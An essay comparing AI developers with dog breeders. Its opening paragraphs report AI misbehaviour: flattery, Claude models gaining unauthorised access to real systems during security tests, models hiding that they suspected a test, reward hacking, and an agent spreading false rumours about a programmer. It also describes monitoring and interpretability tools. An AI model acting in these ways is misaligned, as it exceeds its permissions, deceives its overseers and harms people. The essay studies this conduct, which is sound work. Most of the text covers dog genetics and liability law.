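Developers describe the character they want in more detail than most breeders did. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged flattery before the GPT-4o update. Anthropic's alignment team works to "develop and implement the ideal persona" for Claude, according to the company's *Alignment* page. But the GPT-4o case shows that a written target has little effect unless someone tests whether the model meets it. A developer may also know of a bad disposition and still not have removed it. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two bad dispositions that the company had already described in documents about earlier models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of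 a narrow task.

Developers can also look for the cause of a disposition in the training data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that appears in the wrong circumstances. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 5 + 8 = 13. They suspect that such habits come from accidental patterns in the post-training examples. If the requests for code in those examples happen to use formal language, for instance, a model may treat formal language as a request for code. To find the causes, they studied Tülu 3, whose developers have published all of its training data. They traced several odd habits to particular patterns in the examples and confirmed the cause by changing the data and training again, a test dog breeders can't do because they can't breed the same litter again without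 one of its ancestors.

Methods for inspecting the model itself have improved but are still far from complete. Lindsey says the Anthropic team turned towards near-term safety work partly because reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, may be getting less reliable as a method of inspection. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The most promising replacement translates a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but its team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change of direction a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

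*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these translators. It uses two copies of the model. One learns to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activity from the description alone, so a description that leaves out too much leads to a poor reconstruction. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. The method does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings in other ways.

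Narrower tools detect a single known problem. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating and that a simple detector can pick up while the model is working. Researchers have found nothing as clear in the tame foxes. Cammarata expects much more from inspection. Researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image-recognition network, but with ordinary improvements to the network's design, 99 to 100% of the neurons there are easy to interpret. Even so, these methods are better at showing what a model is doing now than how the next round of rewards will change it.

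Inheritance works differently as well. A puppy gets a new mixture of its parents' genes but nothing they learned, so a well-trained dog can have badly behaved pups. A copy of a model gets every weight, and so everything the model learned in training. Brennan and colleagues use this in a mathematical model where copies of an AI agent multiply if they take the action their surroundings reward and disappear if they don't. Suppose the surroundings reward finishing the task in 80% of rounds and obeying a rule of conduct in the other 20%, and all copies face the same round at once. If every copy always chooses the task, the whole line dies out the first time the rule is rewarded. In the long run, the line grows fastest if 80% of the copies choose the task and 20% the rule, even though each copy is then right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

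In the same mathematical model, an agent that has learned good conduct among people gradually loses it if later training rewards only finishing tasks. The more good conduct the agent has learned, the longer it takes to lose. Brennan and colleagues tried these ideas on small neural networks and don't claim that deployed language models work by the same mechanism.

Two dogs from one litter may differ a good deal in temperament, but exact copies of a model have the same dispositions. They differ only in their circumstances, such as a deployer's instructions, and in the chance involved in choosing each word. A thorough test of one copy therefore applies to every copy, but any fault it misses is also in every copy. OpenAI's flattering update reached users in two days, whereas a bad-tempered line of dogs would have spread one litter at a time. But OpenAI had also kept the old weights, and once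 it decided to withdraw the update, it needed only about 24 hours to restore the previous version.

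## How much does a breed label tell you about one dog?

The founders of most modern breeds selected mainly for looks, so we should expect temperament to vary a good deal within each breed.

### What owners reported about 18,385 dogs

*Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (Morrill, Hekman and colleagues, 2022) measured this variation in pet dogs. The researchers surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs, mostly American and about half of them purebred, and obtained DNA from 2,155 of the dogs. The surveys had 110 questions about behaviour, such as how often the dog howls. The researchers grouped questions whose answers tended to go together into eight broader "factors", such as human sociability (how comfortable the dog is around people) and biddability (how readily it responds to direction).

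According to the paper's abstract, most behavioural traits were more than 25% heritable. The detailed results are a little weaker, since only three of the eight factors and 38 of the 83 questions exceeded 25%. Retrieving was the most heritable single behaviour, at about 53%.

Among confirmed purebred dogs from 78 breeds, breed explained an average of 8.9% of the variation in behaviour, ranging from 3.4% to 25.3% depending on the trait. Its effect on the physical traits that define breeds was about five times as large.

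If you guessed a dog's score on some trait using the average for all dogs, you would typically be wrong by about one standard deviation. If breed explained 9% of the variation and you guessed the breed's average instead, your typical error would fall to √(1 − 0.09), or about 0.95 standard deviations. Even for the trait with the strongest breed effect, it would fall only to about 0.86.

The factor closest to aggression is the "agonistic threshold", which covers how easily something frightening, uncomfortable or annoying provokes the dog. Morrill and colleagues describe breed as "almost uninformative" about it. That leaves room for a small effect, which can matter for rare events, so the National Canine Research Council overstates the finding when its summary of the study calls this, for practical purposes, no effect at all. The factor is also based on owners' ratings of their pets' tempers,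 not on a count of bites, and dogs put down after a serious attack would usually be missing from such a survey.

### Why heritable behaviour can vary so much within a breed

Genes can matter for behaviour even though breed matters so little, because heritability counts all the genetic differences between dogs, while breed captures only the differences between breed averages. If friendly and unfriendly Labradors differ genetically, that adds to the heritability of friendliness but doesn't make the label "Labrador" more informative. Morrill and colleagues checked this by recalculating heritability after adjusting for broad differences in ancestry, and most of the estimates barely changed. One of the exceptions was biddability, whose estimate fell from about 31% to 20%. It is also one of the traits that breed predicts best.

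Of 65 DNA regions linked to physical traits, 25 differed unusually strongly between breeds, as one would expect if breeders had selected for looks. Only 38 of the 515 regions linked to behaviour differed that strongly. Morrill and colleagues found no evidence that breeders had deliberately produced the behavioural differences between modern breeds, but they say their sample was too small to detect subtle, recent selection.

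Owners' answers are a weak point in the study. Someone who buys a golden retriever expecting a friendly dog may rate it as friendlier than it is, or may raise it in a way that makes it friendly. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked at 1,002 mutts with less than 45% of their ancestry from any one breed. People are bad at guessing such dogs' ancestry by eye, so breed stereotypes should have much less influence on how owners treat or describe them.

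Breed ancestry explained about 9% of the variation in the mutts' factor scores, so some breed differences seem to be genetic. Mutts with more border collie ancestry were more biddable, for example, and owners of purebred border collies reported the same. The results for mutts did not support other stereotypes. Owners of purebred Labradors described their dogs as unusually sociable with people, but Labrador ancestry made little difference to sociability in mutts.

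### "Breed means nothing" is also wrong

Many press reports presented the study as proof that breed was meaningless. In *Breed, Behavior, and Mutt Genomics*, Hekman, the study's second author, objects to this reading. She points out that the journal's editors wrote an introduction advising people not to use breed when choosing a pet, although the study had not examined how best to choose one. She concludes that breed is a poor guide to the behaviour of a dog you already have in front of you, so you need to assess the dog itself. But she thinks searching within certain breeds may improve your chances of finding a dog with a particular trait.

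Based on owners' answers, 40% of golden retrievers rank in the top quarter of all dogs for human sociability, compared with 22% of mutts. Someone who wants a very sociable dog therefore has much better odds with a golden retriever, but most golden retrievers still fall outside the top quarter.

Elinor Karlsson, the study's senior author, seems to understate the difference. The Broad Institute's *Dog genetics suggest that behavior is more than just breed* quotes her as saying that a golden retriever is "only marginally more likely" to be friendlier than a mutt or a dachshund. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the survey figures imply that a random golden retriever would outscore a random mutt about 64% of the time and a random dachshund about 72% of the time, though owners' expectations may explain some of that difference.

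The same survey gives little support to the usual picture of dangerous breeds. American pit bull terriers were 1.4 times as likely as a randomly selected dog to be in the top quarter for sociability with people, the same figure as for Labradors. German shepherds, Chihuahuas and dachshunds were all less likely than average to be there. (A dog can be sociable and still bite, and these are again owners' ratings.)

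Hekman adds that one breed name can cover several different populations. A Labrador may come from a line bred for field work, for shows, as pets or as assistance dogs, and she expects these lines to behave differently. The study grouped them together. *The Genetic Architecture of Behavior in the German Shepherd Dog* supports her point, using a standardised behaviour test instead of owners' opinions. Its 373 German shepherds fell into genetically distinct working and show populations, which differed on most of the test's scores. A buyer who asks which line a puppy comes from may therefore learn more than one who asks only about the breed.

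Other researchers who test dogs directly also find inherited differences. *Natural Born Detourers* reports that dogs from working breeds with a certain ancestry were better at learning from others how to get around an obstacle. Pongrácz and Dobos cite a Swedish study of many thousands of tested dogs that found a weak to moderate genetic influence on five kinds of behaviour, one of which was threatening and fearful behaviour towards others. These findings don't conflict with Morrill and colleagues' figures, because a difference between averages can be inherited and useful to a breeder but of little use for predicting what one dog will do.

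### Genetic tests that measured the breed instead of the dog

A breed label predicts little about one dog, but the dog's own DNA might predict more. Companies already sell tests on that promise. *A new future for dog breeding* notes that one of them, Wisdom Panel, has advertised that its test can explain why a dog herds the family after dinner or hates baths.

Lord, Sohrab and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic testing predicts appearance but not behavior in dogs*, checked 151 genetic variants that earlier studies had linked to behaviour. They compared DNA from 3,277 dogs with survey answers about the same dogs to check, for example, whether those with a supposed "fear" variant were more fearful. None of the variants predicted behaviour as the earlier studies had reported, but many predicted appearance, such as height or ear shape.

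Lord and colleagues blame a shortcut in the earlier work. Researchers often had DNA from one set of dogs and behaviour scores from another, so they gave each dog the average score for its breed. Suppose that owners of a short-legged breed report more fear than owners of a long-legged one. Every dog of the short-legged breed then gets the same high fear score, including the bold ones. Any variant that most of these dogs carry will seem to be associated with fear, including those that shorten their legs. Something close to this happened in a case described in The Star's *Understanding dogs' genetics* (2026), where a variant previously linked to fear and aggression turned out to be associated with leg length and height. Lord and colleagues, quoted in Smith's *Why is my dog like this?* (2025), call the method "inherently circular". It assumes that breed stands for behaviour and then finds that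 a breed's genes are associated with its behaviour.

Even data on individual dogs can produce such errors. Morrill and colleagues found a genetic variant that seemed to affect whether dogs stay focused despite distractions. It lay close to a gene for coat length, and the link to focus disappeared once they accounted for coat length.

Genes can still affect temperament, as they seem to have done in Belyaev's foxes. Lord and colleagues conclude that many genes affect behaviour, each slightly, so a test of a few variants can't predict it. They think useful predictions would need far larger samples, perhaps hundreds of thousands of dogs.

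Another approach is to study a single breed, so that differences between breeds can't distort the results. In *GWAS for behavioral traits in golden retrievers*, Alex, Gennotte and colleagues (2025) studied 1,343 dogs whose owners had completed a long behaviour questionnaire, and had usable DNA from 1,187 of them. They looked for genetic markers that were more common in, for example, fearful dogs than in the others. They found 21 genetic regions linked to eight of the 14 traits. Twelve regions passed their strict statistical threshold, and nine passed only a looser one. The eight traits included aggression towards other dogs, but not towards strangers or owners.

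About half of the variation in aggression towards other dogs among these golden retrievers was associated with genetic differences, although the margin of error was wide (51%, give or take 15 percentage points). The dogs all had the same breed label, so the label could not have predicted any of that variation.

One region may also be an example of a correlated response. It contains a gene that strongly affects body size, and dogs with one version of the marker there weighed more and were less energetic. Earlier researchers had suggested that links between this gene and behaviour were spurious, perhaps because people treat small dogs differently. Alex and colleagues thought a difference of under three kilograms per copy of the marker was unlikely to change how a golden retriever lives, and heavier dogs in the sample were not generally less energetic. They therefore think this gene, or one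 near it, affects both size and behaviour.

These regions may not matter in other breeds, and one marker is a weak predictor even in golden retrievers. But they suggest that DNA can be informative when researchers measure the behaviour of individual dogs within one population. *Genomic information increases prediction accuracy of behavior traits of Labrador Retrievers* (Riser, Russenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports that DNA data improved predictions of behaviour in guide dogs.

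### Why a small average difference can matter for rare events

Dangerous-dog laws are aimed at rare extremes rather than the typical dog, and the share of variation that breed explains is a poor guide to those extremes. The following example uses invented numbers and is not an estimate for any breed.

Suppose that a tenth of all dogs belong to a group whose average on some trait is 0.5 standard deviations higher than that of other dogs. Both sets follow bell curves of the same width. If p is the group's share of all dogs and d the difference in averages, the variance due to group membership is

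p(1 − p)d² = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.0225

The variance within each set is 1, so the total variance is 1.0225, and which set a dog belongs to explains 0.0225/1.0225, or about 2%, of the variation. Now suppose that only dogs above some threshold do serious harm, where the threshold is measured in standard deviations above the average of the other dogs.

| Threshold | Other dogs above it | Group's dogs above it | Ratio |
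|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.023% | 7.3 |

At a threshold of 3, the group's dogs are about 4.6 times as likely as other dogs to be dangerous, even though membership explains only 2% of the variation. The ratio grows with the threshold because a bell curve drops by a larger proportion with each step towards its end, so a small shift matters most there.

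The label is still a very poor guide to one dog. Out of 100,000 dogs, 10,000 would belong to the group, and about 62 of those would pass the threshold of 3, along with about 122 of the other 90,000. The group would account for about a third of the dangerous dogs, but 9,938 of its 10,000 members would not be dangerous. Supporters and opponents of a ban can therefore both quote accurate figures, because dogs in the group would be 4.6 times as likely to be dangerous as other dogs, but very few of them would be.

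The example also shows why Morrill and colleagues' low figures can't rule out one unusually dangerous breed. If the group made up 1% of dogs instead of 10%, membership would explain only about 0.25% of the variation, but its members would still be 4.6 times as likely as other dogs to pass the threshold. A breed might also have the same average as other dogs but vary more. If its standard deviation were 10% larger, its members would be about 2.4 times as likely to pass the threshold, and comparing averages would not reveal the difference.

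This calculation doesn't show that any such breed exists. It assumes that the bell curve holds at its far end, where surveys include few dogs, and that serious attacks depend on one trait with a fixed threshold. In reality, attacks also depend on the dog's upbringing, its keeper and what the victim was doing. To find out whether a breed is more dangerous, researchers would need to divide the number of serious bites by dogs of that breed by the number of such dogs, and both numbers are often unreliable or missing.

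### How often dogs bite and how much damage they do

How often a type of dog bites is separate from how severe its bites are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 small dogs bite ten people a year and 1% of the bites need surgery, while 100 large dogs bite two people a year and 10% of the bites need surgery. The large dogs bite a fifth as often but cause twice as many operations, 0.2 a year compared with 0.1.

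Ireland restricts 11 dog breeds. Supporters of breed-specific laws first argued that these dogs were more inclined to be aggressive, and more recently that they can injure people more severely, according to Creedon and Ó’Súilleabháin (2017), in *Dog bite injuries to humans and the use of breed-specific legislation*. Irish dog control officers seem to make the same distinction. Of the 16 who answered, nine thought the listed breeds could do more damage than other dogs of similar size, but only three thought they were more aggressive.

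To test the claim about damage, Creedon and Ó’Súilleabháin advertised a survey for anyone who had ever been bitten by a dog in the Republic of Ireland. They left out mixed breeds and puppies, as well as small breeds, so as to compare dogs of similar size. That left 140 bites, 40 by listed breeds and 100 by others. The victims rated the depth and number of their wounds on a standard scale and described their treatment, and a nurse sorted the treatments into four levels.

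There was no statistically significant difference between listed and other breeds in the severity of bites or the medical treatment victims needed. The two most severe categories accounted for 22.5% of bites by listed breeds and 30% of bites by other breeds. But 70% of people bitten by listed breeds needed at least a visit to a doctor, compared with 53% of those bitten by other breeds. The four most serious cases, which involved surgery, fractures or repeated hospital visits, all followed bites by unlisted breeds.

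This is weak evidence that the listed breeds are no worse. Creedon and Ó'Súilleabháin calculated that 140 bites were enough to detect a medium or large difference, but that detecting a small one would have required about 1,100. The victims volunteered and were recalling events that might have happened decades earlier. None of the bites was fatal, since only survivors could answer. Of the 40 bites by listed breeds, 28 came from German shepherds and none from pit bull terriers, so the study mostly compares German shepherds with border collies, Labradors and a mixture of other breeds.

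Official bite records may make breeds with a bad reputation look worse than they are, because people may be more willing to report bites by those dogs. Victims in the study said that they or someone else had reported seven of the 40 bites by listed breeds to the police or animal control, but only seven of the 100 bites by other breeds.

The argument from size and strength is more plausible than the argument from temperament, at least when it compares large dogs with small ones. A heavy dog can knock over an adult, unlike a very small one, though small dogs have occasionally killed people too. The Irish survey can't test this argument because it excluded small breeds. More specific claims about the bite force of particular breeds are less well supported. Creedon and Ó’Súilleabháin cite a review that traced such claims through the literature and found chains of papers citing one another, some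 of which contained no data on bite force.

In Morrill and colleagues' surveys, a dog's size had virtually no effect on its behaviour. Breeds differ far more consistently in size than in temperament, so a breed label is a better guide to how much damage a dog could do than to how likely it is to bite. But anyone can measure a dog's size directly, without knowing its breed.

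## Who answers for a dog's temperament: the breeder, the seller or the keeper?

When a dog bites someone in England or the United States, its keeper is nearly always the one who has to pay, if anyone does. The breeder chose the dog's parents and may have known their tempers well, but rarely owes the victim anything once the puppy has a new owner.

### What the keeper knew

In *Liability for animals*, Mulheron (2016) describes the old English common-law rule. The keeper of a wild animal, such as a tiger, was strictly liable, meaning that he had to pay for the harm it did whether or not he had been careless. The keeper of a tame animal was strictly liable only if he knew that particular animal had a vicious tendency. Camels counted as tame. When a camel in a London zoo crushed the hand of a visitor who was feeding it apples, the keeper did not have to pay, because he didn't know that it had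 ever bitten anyone.

The keeper's knowledge could come from hearsay or from his household, and in one case a nine-year-old girl's knowledge was enough to make her father liable. The keeper only had to know that the animal was inclined to attack, and did not have to know why.

American courts adopted much the same rule. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), the Washington Court of Appeals quoted it from a 1904 judgment. By 2006, about half of US jurisdictions had gone further and made owners pay for dog bites whether or not they knew the dog was dangerous, according to *There Are No Bad Dogs, Only Bad Owners* (2006). *The House of Lords and the Animals Act* (2003) sets out one argument for strict liability, that it seems fair when keepers can control a risk much better than its potential victims can.

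### The three requirements of section 2(2)

In England and Wales, the UK Parliament replaced the old rule with the *Animals Act 1971*. A keeper is still strictly liable for any animal of a "dangerous species", but only a species that is "not commonly domesticated in the British Islands" can qualify, which leaves out dogs. They come under section 2(2), which makes the keeper liable if the victim proves three things:

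- (a) The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal did cause it.
- (b) That likelihood was due to characteristics "not normally found in animals of the same species", or not normally found in them "except at particular times or in particular circumstances".
- (c) The keeper knew of those characteristics. The knowledge of an employee in charge of the animal, or of a child under 16 in the household who is also its keeper, can count too.

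For (a), "likely" means reasonably to be expected. Courts readily accept that a bite from an Alsatian or a bull mastiff is likely to be severe. But a runner lost his case after Hector, a 12.5-stone (79 kg) Great Dane, bumped into him and he fell down a slope and broke his ankle. Hector had never done more than bark at people from a few metres away, so this kind of injury was not reasonably to be expected.

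Courts have had the most trouble with requirement (b). In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, had to decide what the requirement's final words meant. One night in 1996, something badly frightened three horses in Devon. They pushed over two fences and ran for about a mile to a dual carriageway, where one of them hit Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The trial judge found that the owners had not been careless about the fencing, and horses normally bolt when frightened enough.

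One reading of (b) protects the owners, because their horses did what any horse would do in those circumstances. An appeal judge had taken this view in 1985, giving the example of a bitch with pups. On the other reading, horses don't normally bolt, and the final words of (b) cover characteristics that appear only in particular circumstances. The Lords chose the second reading by three votes to two, so the owners had to pay. Lord Nicholls thought there were policy arguments on both sides. People who keep an animal they know can be dangerous should perhaps bear the risk, but the ordinary risks of common animals are part of the "give and take of life". He said it was for Parliament to weigh these arguments.

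Mulheron objects that (b) now seems to cover almost every injury, since whatever an animal did was usually normal for its kind in those particular circumstances. It still excludes accidents that don't show a characteristic, such as a cow stumbling onto someone. In a 2012 case, two of three judges also doubted that a reaction seen in fewer than 1% of horses could count as a characteristic.

The decision affects (c) as well, because a keeper may know how a species behaves without having seen this animal do it. A dog's clean record therefore does not always protect its keeper. In one case a rider won although the horse that reared and fell on her had been docile and had never reared before. But a farmer was not liable when a cow separated from her calf climbed a gate, jumped a cattle grid and caused a fatal crash. According to the textbook chapter *Animals*, this was because there was no evidence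 that cows in general become so agitated at weaning.

The keeper has some defences even if the victim proves all three requirements. A barmaid who entered a London scrapyard at night, knowing that an untrained Alsatian roamed there, could not recover damages for its attack because she had accepted the risk.

### Abnormal compared with what?

A temperament can be normal for a breed and abnormal for dogs in general, or the reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average dog snaps at 5 of every 100 visitors, the average guarding-breed dog at 15, and the average gentle-breed dog at 1.

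| Dog | Snaps at | Compared with all dogs | Compared with its breed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, guarding breed | 15 in 100 | Abnormal | Normal |
| B, gentle breed | 5 in 100 | Normal | Abnormal |

If (b) contained only its first half, comparing each dog with all dogs could make A's keeper strictly liable but not B's. Comparing each dog with its own breed could make B's keeper strictly liable but not A's, although A is three times as likely to snap. The more dangerous the breed, the harder it would then be for a victim to show that a dog was abnormal.

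English courts nevertheless compare a dog with others of its breed. The Act's definition of "species" includes "sub-species and variety", and in *Hunt v Wallis* (1994) the court read this as requiring it to compare a border collie with other border collies. The claimant said the collie had been unruly in a way uncharacteristic of the breed. He lost, and Gatehouse Chambers' *Animal strikes and the law* lists the case among several failed claims by people struck by dogs.

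*Curtis v Betts* (1990) shows how a victim can win despite the comparison with the breed. Max, a bull mastiff weighing about 10 stone (64 kg), was known as docile and lazy. Lee Curtis, a ten-year-old neighbour, went up to Max while its owners were moving it from the house to their Land Rover, and Max savaged his face. Max was a normal bull mastiff, so the first half of (b) did not help Lee. But the court found that bull mastiffs tend to be fierce when defending what they see as their territory, which for Max included the back of the Land Rover. That was a characteristic found only in particular circumstances, so the owners were liable.

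The choice of comparison matters most for features that a breed has all the time, like size. A bull mastiff is unusually large for a dog but not for a bull mastiff. In a 2006 case about a horse that moved into the path of a car, the Court of Appeal held that the horse's weight could not satisfy (b), because it was normal for horses. If courts treat a dog's size in the same way, (b) excludes the feature that a breed label predicts best. Morrill and colleagues found that breed predicts almost nothing about how easily a dog is provoked, so a court that asks what is "normal for the breed" may be relying on a stereotype. And for a mongrel, such as the Alsatian cross in *Smith v Ainger* (1990), the Act doesn't specify whether to compare it with Alsatians, other crosses or all dogs.

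Even when the breed is clear, the result can depend on how judges describe the characteristic. In *Gloster v Greater Manchester Police* (2000), a police dog called Jack slipped its collar when its handler fell, and bit an officer who was chasing a suspect. Few German shepherds have learned to chase and bite people, but Lord Justice Pill thought the relevant characteristic was the ability to respond to training, which he called "the hallmark of the breed". By that description Jack was a normal German shepherd, and the officer lost. An earlier judge had described a similar dog's trained tendency to bite as a characteristic German shepherds don't normally have.

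Lady Justice Hale agreed that the officer should lose, but her reason was that Jack was unlikely to cause this damage except in a very unusual combination of events. She also accepted that a characteristic could be inborn or learned, partly because it would often be impossible to tell which. A victim therefore doesn't have to prove whether a dog's temper came from its genes or its upbringing.

### American courts and dangerous breeds

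The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential but non-binding summary of American law, states a similar rule in section 23. An owner is strictly liable if he "knows or has reason to know" that his animal has dangerous tendencies "abnormal for the animal's category", and those tendencies cause the harm. "Reason to know" is easier to prove than the actual knowledge that English law requires. A comment on the section suggests that courts might in future treat some sexes or breeds as unusually dangerous for their species, and hold the owner strictly liable without proof that he knew anything bad about the individual animal.

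Jay Rhodes was 82 when a friend's ram knocked him down and kept butting him for as long as half an hour, breaking five ribs, his breastbone and his shoulder. He refused to accuse his friend of negligence and instead asked a Washington court to hold every ram's owner strictly liable. The court declined, holding that an aggressive temper is normal for rams and part of what makes them useful for breeding, and that negligence law already requires more care with a more dangerous animal.

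Maryland's highest court had taken the opposite position on dogs in *Tracey v. Solesky* (2012). According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, it classed pit bulls and their crosses as inherently dangerous, so knowing the dog's breed was enough to make an owner, or a landlord with control over the dog's presence, liable for an attack. Four months later, the same court (Court of Appeals of Maryland, 2012) removed crosses from the ruling because the case had not involved one. A statute has since superseded the decision, as the Connecticut Court of Appeals (2019) noted.

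England and Maryland used breed in opposite ways. In England, the owner of a dog from a fierce breed can argue under the first half of (b) that its temper is normal for the breed, whereas the Maryland court compared pit bulls with other dogs and counted the breed against the owner.

### What reaches the breeder

A breeder who sells a puppy normally stops being its keeper. The Animals Act defines a keeper as someone who owns or possesses the animal, or who heads a household in which a child under 16 does. A former keeper remains liable only until someone else becomes the keeper. So if the dog bites a stranger two years after the sale, section 2(2) applies to the buyer, even if the breeder knew more about the dog's relatives.

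The victim could try to prove that the breeder was negligent. The Court of Appeal decided a typical case, *Draper v Hodder*, in 1972. Francis Hodder, a breeder, had about thirty dogs at his home in Dorset, mostly Jack Russell terriers. One morning in 1968, seven puppies ran out through an ungated entrance and bit Gary Draper, a three-year-old neighbour, about a hundred times. His family failed under the old rule because they could not show that Hodder knew any of the dogs to be vicious, but they won in negligence because he had not taken reasonable care to keep the pack on his land.

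Hodder's lawyer complained that this amounted to "breed scienter", meaning that the court was holding Hodder liable for what he knew about Jack Russells in general. But Hodder's mistake was letting the puppies out, which a keeper who had never bred a dog could also have done. Courts have rarely decided claims against breeders for producing a dog with a bad temperament. The negligence cases that Mulheron describes are about how people handled or enclosed animals, not which ones they chose to breed from.

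One likely reason is that causation is hard to prove. Suppose that 4% of ordinary puppies grow up to bite someone, but 6% of puppies from one breeder's line do, though they are raised the same way. Breeding accounts for only a third of the biters in that line, so a victim could not show that it more likely than not made the difference. The line would have to produce biters at more than twice the ordinary rate, and few breeders keep records that could prove this. (The dog would not exist without the mating, but the same is true of a dog bred from gentle parents.) The breeder could also blame the keeper, who had years to train the dog and could have kept it on a lead.

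Misdescription is easier to prove. If a seller says a dog has never bitten anyone, knowing that it has, a buyer who relied on the statement can claim for misrepresentation in English law. A professional seller must also supply a dog that matches its description. But "lovely temperament" may be only an opinion, and an eight-week-old puppy has no history for a seller to misstate. These claims also belong to the buyer, so a stranger whom the dog bites would still have to prove negligence, for example by showing that the seller had hidden a known danger.

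### Rules about breeding itself

Some rules apply before a puppy is born, but most of them protect the puppy. England's 2018 licensing regulations forbid licensed breeders to breed from a dog if its genotype, phenotype or health gives reason to expect harm to the health or welfare of the dog or its offspring. "Phenotype" means an animal's observable traits, which can include behaviour, so the rule arguably covers a bitch so fearful that her pups would probably suffer from the same fear. But it does not cover a confident, healthy dog whose pups would probably bite people, unless the pups' own welfare would suffer.

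Section 11b of Germany's Animal Welfare Act is also mainly about health. It forbids breeding when breeders should expect offspring with inherited defects that cause pain, suffering or harm, including inherited behavioural disorders that make the animal suffer. In 2001 the federal parliament extended the ban to inherited increases in aggression. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the extension in 2004 because parliament's power to legislate on animal welfare did not cover a breeding ban meant to protect people.

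Norway's Animal Welfare Act forbids breeding that passes on genes that harm an animal's physical or mental functions. In 2023 the country's Supreme Court ruled that breeding cavalier King Charles spaniels with one another broke this law because of the breed's inherited heart and skull diseases. "Mental functions" could include temperament, but this case was about health. It shows that a court can hold breeders responsible for a foreseeable result of their choice of parents, even if they did not intend it.

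The UK's *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* is an exception. To protect the public, it forbids people to breed from or sell certain types of dog, but it applies whatever the parents' temperament.

### Is it wrong to breed from a line that bites?

The moral case against a breeder can succeed where the legal one fails, because it does not depend on proving what caused a particular bite. A breeder who knows that a line of dogs tends to bite, and could breed from calmer ones, exposes other people to a risk for little reason by continuing the line. Knowing which genes are responsible would not change what the breeder ought to do. The English licensing rule already works this way, since a dog's observable traits can be enough to rule out breeding from it, whatever their cause.

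The breeder's equation gives a rough estimate of the risk from breeding aggressive dogs. Suppose aggression has a heritability of 0.3 and both parents are two standard deviations above the mean for it. Their pups will average 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. If only dogs more than three standard deviations above the mean do serious harm, about 0.8% of these pups will be dangerous, roughly six times the 0.13% rate among dogs in general. More than 99% of the pups would still be harmless. A breeder who has seen how the parents behave may therefore know something important about the pups that cannot be learned from a breed label.

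Rodney MacHugh, the owner of the ram in Washington, had bred sheep for over thirty years and said of his rams that "if they're the least bit mean, they go real quick." He had chosen this ram as the friendliest of three. A breeder who takes this care has done much of what we can reasonably ask, even if an animal then turns out badly.

The usual reply is that rearing and custody explain much of a dog's behavior. Jack bit because of its police training, and Hodder could have used a gate to prevent the attack on Gary Draper. A heritability of 0.3 also means that most of the differences between dogs have other causes, including upbringing, although some of the remainder may be measurement error. *There Are No Bad Dogs, Only Bad Owners* argues that strict liability ignores the relationship between dogs and people.

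This is a good reason to make the keeper pay first, since the keeper can usually prevent a bite whatever the dog's temperament. But the breeder can also be to blame for the same injury. Temperament is partly inherited. Fox pups from the aggressive line stayed aggressive when tame mothers raised them, though dogs from an ordinary litter differ much less than the aggressive and tame fox lines do. Puppies also usually spend their first eight weeks or so with the breeder, who is therefore responsible for some of their rearing too.

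The reply also assumes that the keeper knows what kind of dog they have. A buyer who knows that a puppy's parents both bit people can train it carefully, muzzle it or choose another puppy. If the breeder says nothing, the buyer may let the dog play with visiting children, and if it bites one of them, much more of the blame belongs to the breeder.

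## What does this suggest about the duties of AI developers?

Most writers who compare machines with animals have the animal's owner in mind rather than its breeder, and that changes who should pay for any harm. If a breeder is to blame for continuing a line of animals that bite, the comparison with breeders might suggest that a company is also to blame for continuing to release models with a dangerous disposition.

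### Machines as animals

The roboticists Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed a "robots as animals" framework in 2009. The philosopher John Danaher's post *Are robots like animals* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019) quotes their main claim, that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for its "negligent supervision", like the owner of a domesticated animal, because both can behave unpredictably. Even the best horse trainer can't control a horse at every moment, but someone still has to pay when it damages a market stall. In 2010 the three roboticists and a colleague added a distinction between safe and dangerous robots, and suggested that bans or restrictions like those on dangerous dogs might suit the dangerous ones.

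Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at MIT, compares robots to animals in her book *The New Breed* (2021). People have long used animals as workers, soldiers and companions, and courts once put animals on trial. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) explains that Darling uses this history to consider who should be responsible when a machine hurts someone. Hardly anyone today would blame a pig for a crime, so thinking of a robot as an animal makes it harder to blame the robot and forget the people behind it. A favourable review by Robotics Through Science Fiction (2022) adds that the comparison avoids disputes about how autonomous a machine must be to count as more than a tool.

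An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute objects to comparing machines with dogs because people make machines directly, and because the comparison could make robots seem partly responsible for what they do.

Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, applies the comparison to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In a July 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, he sorts agents by how dangerous they are and how closely they are tied to a responsible party who can control them.

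| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: an Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount the airline didn't want to honour | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

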